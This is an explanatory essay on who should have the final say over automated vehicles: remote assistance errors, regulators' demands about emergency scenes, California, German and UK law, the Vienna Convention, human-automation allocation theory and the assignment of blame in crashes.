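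A mistake in Austin, Texas, shows that an automated car can fail to reject bad advice from remote staff. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

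Neither a slow connection nor an agent without a US driving licence seems a likely cause, though Markey's office asks about both. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo staff without US licences are overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so even a picture half a second old should have shown them. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or hurried. Waymo judges its agents partly on how long they take. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

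Waymo's software can reject a path that it classifies as unsafe, but the lane beside the bus was presumably clear, so this check did not stop the car from following the advice. The car had requested help because its software could not confidently determine the one fact that made driving on illegal, so it had no good way to detect a wrong answer. An on-board check protects against advice that would cause a collision the software can predict, but it offers much less protection against a person who misreads the situation.

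For questions like this, where a wrong answer removes a precaution, a company could require two agents to agree or have the car wait until the bus moves off. If each agent were wrong once in 200 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. The real improvement would be smaller, since both would see the same pictures, but the only drawback would be a short delay.

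Agents also join each scene without having seen what led up to it. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for that reason, but a remote agent has only seconds to catch up. Agents avoid the boredom of constant watching, but they need questions they can answer correctly from a brief look.

### When every vehicle asks at once

Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut left traffic signals dark across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked traffic, according to The Verge. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in streets that were already congested.

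Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 600 cars reach dark traffic signals at about the same time, and each of 70 agents needs 30 seconds to answer a request. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than four minutes. If every car then reaches another dark signal after two minutes, 300 requests arrive each minute and the queue never clears. In practice, fewer than 70 agents would be available because some would be helping cars in other cities.

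Hiring more remote staff is an expensive way to handle overloads that happen a few times a year. Zoox's letter describes offering fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are overloaded. That should work when requests for help build over an hour, but much less well when a whole district loses power in a minute.

The better remedy is a car that can continue cautiously without an answer. Aurora requires that an unanswered request never affect the safety of its lorries, which pull off the road by themselves if necessary. Waymo's cars can likewise look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. But a manoeuvre that is safe for one car can cause trouble when hundreds do it at once, particularly in narrow streets that fire engines need. Regulators should therefore test how a whole fleet, not only a single car, behaves in a power cut or network failure.

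### What NHTSA's July letter demands

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a recent, disturbing trend". Over several months, the regulator had found a clear pattern of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had entered scenes where crews were still working, or had blocked an ambulance or fire crew. Others had not reacted properly to obvious warnings such as flares, smoke or a row of cones.

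In the letter, NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks an ability it needs, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions. It asked developers to focus on the problem immediately, said it would hold meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that didn't deal with significant safety concerns. There appears to be no published account of what the developers proposed.

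The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the letter doesn't name any company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies the target as Waymo, which by then ran driverless cars in 11 American cities. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that after a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer moved it. Emergency workers in Austin and San Francisco have complained about such incidents.

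NHTSA's letter doesn't give the number of incidents or compare driverless cars with human drivers, who also block ambulances, so it can't show that driverless cars do it more often per mile. The problem is worth treating as serious even if they don't, because a driverless car can be harder to move. Most human drivers will move within seconds if a firefighter shouts at them. If a driverless car doesn't understand the shout, the firefighter has to phone the company, talk to its staff through the car's speaker or get into the driver's seat.

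### What California lets responders do

California had already legislated for this. Its new law took effect on 1 July 2026, a week before NHTSA's letter, and applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board, whether or not they are carrying passengers. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the text, which gives emergency officials these powers:

| Power | Time limit | Main weakness |
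|---|---|---|
| Telephone the company | A person answers within 30 seconds | Answering is not the same as moving the car |
| Speak to staff through the vehicle | An official reaches a person within 30 seconds | Needs a working connection |
| Order vehicles to leave or avoid an area | The company instructs its fleet within two minutes | No limit on how long the vehicles take to leave |
| Use the vehicle's manual override | None | Only some vehicles have one |

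The person who answers must know what the vehicle is doing. They must also be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law joins these abilities with "or", a company might argue that being able to immobilise the car is enough, even though this would do little to help an ambulance crew stuck behind it.

The time limits are hard for a call centre to meet, yet they are long in an emergency. An ambulance at 50 km/h covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds and 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. If the call takes 30 seconds to connect, the officer takes 20 seconds to explain and the agent takes 20 seconds to look and respond, the car has blocked the road for more than a minute before it starts to move. An officer in the driver's seat could move it sooner, but only if it has driving controls and the officer can use them. In a robotaxi without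 a steering wheel, the officer depends on the company, which is partly why AAMVA wants such vehicles to keep a manual brake.

The order to clear an area is the most useful of the four powers because it can keep cars away before they get in anyone's way. The law calls it an emergency geofencing message. It must state how long the closure will last, and officials can extend it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company whose vehicles ignore such an order may face restrictions or lose its permit. The order can't help until someone has sent it, so in the first minutes the cars still need to recognise flashing lights and cones themselves.

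The California DMV's April 2026 rules also regulate remote staff. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a remote assistant to hold a driving licence, follow a police officer's commands during a traffic stop, and be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. A remote driver also needs a special permit and at least three years with a valid licence. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements to commercial services.

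Each company must also publish a plan that tells responders how to approach the vehicle, check whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power, tow it and get passengers out. These instructions help in a fire, when there may be no time to call anyone, but crews must learn a different set for every make. A standard way to switch off automated driving would be easier to remember under pressure.

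Some of these requirements may not survive a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a legal analysis, suggests that California may be encroaching on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design by requiring particular equipment, such as the voice link. A national standard would settle the matter and also help crews outside California.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it during operation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

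Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. Under the German law, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether the vehicle may proceed. If a supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely. The supervisor must also contact the passengers after any such stop.

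This division is sensible because a person can better judge when breaking a traffic rule is justified, while the vehicle can detect a cyclist who appeared after the camera sent the video. The German law is less specific than California's about what a firefighter at the scene can demand. California's law is less clear about what happens when an officer tells the car to do something its software refuses to do, such as mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through.

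The two could be combined so that an officer's instruction, once staff have confirmed it, overrides the car's traffic rules but not its braking for people. For the last few metres, staff could drive the car remotely at low speed, as Tesla allows and Waymo has prepared to do. At 2 mph, a car moves six metres in less than seven seconds, and that distance is often enough to open a gap.

### Keeping the wrong people out

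Any channel that lets an outsider stop or move a vehicle can be abused. A thief might pose as a police officer by phone, an employee might misuse a tool, or an attacker might break into the company's network. The danger grows with the number of vehicles a command affects. Wrongly stopping one car can endanger its passenger and hold up traffic on a street, and stopping 3,000 at once could block ambulances across a city.

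Companies usually authenticate the people and devices that send commands, and encrypt the connection. According to the letters to Senator Markey, Waymo gives each agent only the functions for which that agent is certified, May Mobility's system rejects expired or unauthorised commands, and Aurora ties every session to a named user. These measures are standard and sensible, but the descriptions come from the companies themselves and are too general for outsiders to judge how well the measures work.

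Limiting what a command can do is a stronger protection, because it still works after someone has stolen a password. Aurora's lorries don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration from anyone, so an intruder can't drive them, but neither can Aurora's staff, even to move a stranded lorry out of the way. Tesla accepts more risk so that its staff can drive its cars remotely, and limits that risk with the low speed limit and checks on the connection and the car. Vehicles can also be allowed to refuse a dangerous command or brake for a person in their path, whoever is giving the orders. Aurora's lorries reject advice that fails their safety checks, but Tesla doesn't say in its letter whether its cars still brake automatically for people while a member of staff is driving.

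Commands to stop need limits too, because a false order could leave a car stationary in a fast lane or trap a passenger beside an attacker. An order for one vehicle should therefore normally produce a controlled stop, and an immediate stop only when moving any further is dangerous. An order for a whole area should come only from officials whom the company can verify. California gives companies 30 business days to make arrangements with each authority that wants to send such orders, which gives them time to agree on how to check the orders. Every order also has a stated duration, so a false one should at least expire.

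## Which principles and laws settle who has the last word?

International road law once required a driver who could control the vehicle at all times. Since July 2022, it has let each country decide whether an automated driving system may take that driver's place. It gives little guidance on who should be able to overrule whom, so countries have had to look elsewhere for principles. Engineers have traditionally asked whether people or machines do a task better, while philosophers have asked whether the machine still acts on human reasons and whether someone can be held responsible for what it does.

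### Dividing the work by who does it better

In 1951 a group of American researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better, as part of a report on future air traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce the list, which in shortened form reads:

| People did better | Machines did better |
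|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
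| Exercising judgement | |

Function allocation means deciding whether a person or a machine should do each task. By this list, emergency braking belongs to the machine because it needs a quick response and a lot of force. Working out what a police officer means by waving traffic through a red light takes improvisation and judgement, so it belongs to a person.

Some entries in Fitts's list are out of date. It treats perceiving patterns as a human strength, but cars now recognise pedestrians in camera images. Fitts's group expected changes like this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be built to do. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation of how people have divided work with machines, but they don't think engineers should follow it literally.

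The list also leaves out arrangements in which a person and a machine both have a say. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. Six of them are shown here with examples from vehicles:

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Driving without assistance |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | A navigation system proposes a route |
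| 5 | Acts if the person approves | A robotaxi proposes a path around a blocked lane to remote staff |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A car announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A car brakes for a pedestrian and sounds an alert |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | An airbag inflates |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't fit neatly into one level. The UN rule requires a warning before a car brakes for another car. This warning resembles the chance to veto at Level 6, but it is too short for a typical driver to respond, so in practice the car is usually at Level 7. The driver can still cancel the braking after it starts, which none of the ten levels describes.

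Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The model shows how much authority one car can have over braking and how little over the trip:

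| Function | Emergency braking | Choosing the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: sensors monitor the road | Medium: the car receives traffic reports |
| Analysing it | High: software predicts a collision | Medium: software estimates journey times |
| Choosing an action | High: the car brakes unless the driver intervenes | Low: the driver picks the destination and may ignore the suggested route |
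| Carrying it out | High: the car applies the brakes | Low: the driver drives there |

Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by how it affects people's performance, and then by factors such as its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. AEB does fairly well on the first test because the driver keeps driving and stays in practice. A Level 3 system does much worse because it does all the driving for long periods and then needs a person to take over.

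### What changes when a machine takes over a task

A harsher criticism is that no list of human and machine strengths can divide the work properly, because automating one task changes the others. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They say designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

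Uber, for example, planned for software to drive its test vehicles and for a person to use their judgement in emergencies. But this gave the person a new job, watching for rare failures, which makes that judgement harder to use. A list that credits people with good judgement doesn't show this effect.

This is a strong argument against treating human abilities as fixed. It is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether a car should brake by itself when a child is 12 metres away, because that still depends mainly on whether the driver or the car can act in time. The two approaches are also closer than the dispute suggests, since Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. How the driver and the car should work together is also unresolved. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink spent ten years debating in the classroom whether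 drivers and cars should steer together or take turns, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) draws on those debates.

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design can have a lot of both and adding automation doesn't have to take control away from people. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while its owner decides what to photograph and whether to keep the picture. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, have to act too quickly for any human control.

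A robotaxi can fit Shneiderman's description. Adding a button that makes it pull over gives passengers more control without making the car any less automated. This works because the passenger and the car decide different things, or decide at different times. If a driver tries to accelerate in the same half second that the car's software commands braking, the car can follow only one command, and averaging the two may be worse than either. His framework is therefore most useful for finding controls that people could have without reducing safety, but it doesn't settle direct conflicts.

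### Can people control a car without touching it?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but nobody had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a definition meant to cover cars as well. They argue that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

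Their definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. In one of their examples, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified those photographs correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that stops for pedestrians only at crossings may behave perfectly for months without tracking the reason for stopping, which is that a person is in the way.

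Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that fails this condition because no one person understands both. Its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

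Neither condition requires a human driver. A driverless taxi could satisfy both with nobody on board if it gave way to people wherever they crossed and kept to the routes and weather in which its makers had tested it, and if an engineer who knew its limits had approved those routes and accepted responsibility for that decision. Uber's car in Tempe had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a trained operator, but it probably failed the first condition because its software could not classify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

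The reasons a vehicle responds to don't have to be those of the person in it, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an automated vehicle should follow society's traffic rules, and sometimes its unwritten conventions, but need not follow one driver's peculiar reading of them. A car that won't exceed the speed limit may therefore be under meaningful human control even if this frustrates its owner. They add that a system under meaningful control isn't necessarily good, since it can faithfully carry out someone's bad intentions.

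Tracking also applies to the fatal crash in Paris, where pressing the accelerator cancelled the automatic braking. The driver apparently thought he was pressing the brake to stop the car. If the car had ignored the pedal, it would have overruled his action but served his purpose, so on this theory it would have been under more human control.

### What critics find vague

That argument works because we know what the Paris driver wanted. A car usually has to guess, and the theory provides no method for doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that designers first have to decide whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. This leaves most of the hard questions to the designers. In Taylor's tests, cars braked for the pedestrian dummy about 94% of the time, and the definition gives no way to judge whether that is enough.

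In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in discussions of the term "meaningful human control" so that designers can use it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make tracking more specific for cars that can be driven by a person or by automation, such as a Tesla with Autopilot, by relating it to Michon's division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational decisions. This approach seems promising because people's reasons differ in how far into the future they extend. A driver's wish to get home safely may conflict with a sudden pull on the wheel, and Michon's division at least lets a designer say which the car should follow.

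For now, meaningful human control is more useful for finding faults in a design than for approving one. A regulator could ask a company to name the person who understands the system's limits and answers for them. The design fails if the company can't, but even if it can, the regulator still has to decide how safe is safe enough.

### What the German and European ethics reports recommend

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, set up by the transport ministry, published 20 rules in 2017 that put particular weight on handovers. Under the rules, it must always be clear whether the person or the system is responsible for control, and the vehicle should record which one is. The software should make abrupt emergency handovers to the driver practically unnecessary. In an emergency, the vehicle must reach a safe state without human help.

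The commission reasoned that machines should adapt to how people communicate and behave, and that people should not have to become better at adapting to machines. This agrees with the evidence on takeover times. A record of who was in control protects both the driver and the manufacturer after a crash, because each has a motive to say the other was in control.

The commission tried to protect personal freedom without giving it absolute priority. It thought automated collision prevention might be ethically required if it could reduce harm, and it would allow systems on the road only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. But it questioned a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles, because this could reduce people to mere parts of a network. The distinction is sensible because automatic emergency braking overrules a driver for a second or two to protect someone else,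 whereas a ban on human driving would remove the choice to drive.

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations. It said manufacturers should prevent unsafe use through design, which discourages them from simply blaming users for foreseeable mistakes. It also treated traffic rules as a means to safety rather than an end, and asked governments to consider when to change a rule, when an automated vehicle may break one, and when the vehicle should hand the decision to a person.

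One answer to that last question is in Germany's 2021 law, which lets a technical supervisor approve a manoeuvre across a solid line. The expert group also called for a fair system for deciding who is culpable when an automated vehicle causes harm. Its position closely resembles the tracing condition but isn't independent support for it, because Santoni de Sio was the group's rapporteur.

### How the Vienna Convention stopped requiring a driver in control

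Neither ethics report is binding, but the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that harmonises traffic rules between countries, binds the countries that joined it. The United States never joined. The treaty's original Article 8, quoted in IOL's *Cars could be driving solo soon*, required drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, "at all times".

By 2013 that sentence had raised doubts about ordinary driver assistance, according to the carmakers' proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). If a car brakes without the driver asking it to, the driver is arguably not in control at that moment.

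| In force | What the Convention accepts |
|---|---|
| Original text | A driver who can control the vehicle at all times |
| 23 March 2016 | Systems that influence the driving, if they meet UN vehicle rules or the driver can override them or switch them off |
| 14 July 2022 | An automated driving system in place of a driver, where national law allows it |

International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* (2016) explains that, under the 2016 amendment, a system qualifies if it meets UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. It doesn't have to meet both conditions. The driver's power to cancel AEB therefore rests mainly on the UN's AEB rule, not on the Convention. If the UN removed that power, as the French crash investigators wanted, it would not seem to breach this part of the Convention.

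The 2016 amendment still assumed that every moving vehicle had a driver. Eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a further change to give more legal certainty (UN Economic and Social Council, 2020). Under the resulting Article 34 bis, the requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how it operates (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS*, 2021).

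The amendment defines such a system as one that performs all the real-time operational and tactical functions of driving on a sustained basis. The definition excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go, so people keep them by default. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, because that acts only briefly.

Other countries had a year to object, and the amendment would have failed only if at least a third of them had rejected it or asked for a conference. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

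Article 34 bis contains no rule about override. A country could require a steering wheel, a stop button for passengers or a remote supervisor, or none of these, and still comply. The article also applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a robotaxi that is legal in one country may have no lawful driver once it crosses the border. The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) takes the view that the treaties already allowed automated vehicles and that the amendment only clarified this.

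### Who answers for the car after a takeover request in Britain?

Britain has since passed one of the most detailed national laws on this question, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who may have to take over is called a "user-in-charge".

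While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and the condition of the vehicle.

The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The demand starts a transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself during this period, and the person keeps their immunity until it ends or they take over. After that they are responsible for the driving, even if they haven't taken control. But the car must be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

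The last requirement prevents the company from using the deadline to avoid its own duties. If a driver ignores the request and the car then stops in a live lane when it could have reached the shoulder, both the driver and the company may be responsible. The Act's fairness depends heavily on the length of the transition period, because responsibility would shift in the same way after two seconds as after twenty, even though taking over in two seconds is much harder.

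Most of this scheme is not yet in use. In 2025 the government brought forward permits for pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to the spring of 2026, and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. A call for evidence on the detailed rules closed in March 2026. The pilots will provide little evidence about the transition period, because a driverless taxi service doesn't depend on a passenger taking over. The rule matters mainly for privately owned cars, which must wait for the full scheme.

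### Should anyone be blamed when there was no time?

Suppose a driver is legally reading in a Level 3 car when a load falls from the lorry ahead. The car misreads the load, makes no takeover request and hits it one second later. The override worked throughout, and the driver could have used it at any moment by turning the wheel. Should they be blamed for not doing so?

Under the tracing condition, the driver who was reading should not be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming someone who lacks them is unfair and hard to defend in court. The driver had a working control but no real opportunity to use it, so responsibility falls on whoever approved a system that could misread a fallen load.

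Lack of time at the last moment doesn't always excuse a person, though. A drunk driver may be unable to react to a child in the road, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. So the test has to include earlier choices:

| Case | Was there time to act? | Earlier fault | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Level 3 driver reads legally, and the car gives no warning | No | None | The company |
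| A Level 3 driver ignores a clear ten-second request | Yes | None needed | The driver, unless ill |
| A driver speeds, and AEB fails to brake | Perhaps not | Chose the speed | Mainly the driver |
| A safety operator looks away, and the system fails | Only if watching | Broke the rule to watch | The operator and the employer |

National laws differ on the first case. Since 2017 German law has required the driver of a car like this to take over when the car asks or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. The British Act ties the loss of immunity to the transition demand. The German rule gives drivers a reason to stay somewhat alert, and may save someone who notices smoke or a burst tyre. But it leaves drivers unsure how far they may look away, and a court that knows the outcome may judge the danger more obvious than it was. The British rule is clearer for the driver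 and puts more pressure on the company to make its warnings reliable.

Aviation has a firmer rule for split-second conflicts. When two aircraft are about to collide, each one's collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, and pilots normally obey. In 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, a crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although their system was signalling them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people. International procedures now direct pilots to follow the system when its instruction conflicts with a controller's. Pilots who do so are acting on a judgement their profession made beforehand, so their obedience isn't a failure to exercise judgement.

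Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that pilots should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must not make this too difficult to check. Uber's engineers fell short of that standard because their software did not signal to the operator when its pause before emergency braking began.

The Tempe case is difficult because the operator was at fault but had been given a job that people do poorly. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) had warned four years earlier that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially when others still hold that person responsible for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

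Operators may stop watching unless they can be punished, which is a fair reason to punish looking at a phone, because that is a choice. It doesn't justify punishing a slow reaction, since the threat of prison doesn't make anyone's reflexes faster. In Britain, victims don't have to wait for a culprit to be found, because the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates them first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

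Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Blaming her for looking away was fair, since an attentive person could probably have stopped the car. But Uber's decisions about staffing, supervision and braking had made her the main safeguard, and the company made those decisions over months, with plenty of time to reconsider them.
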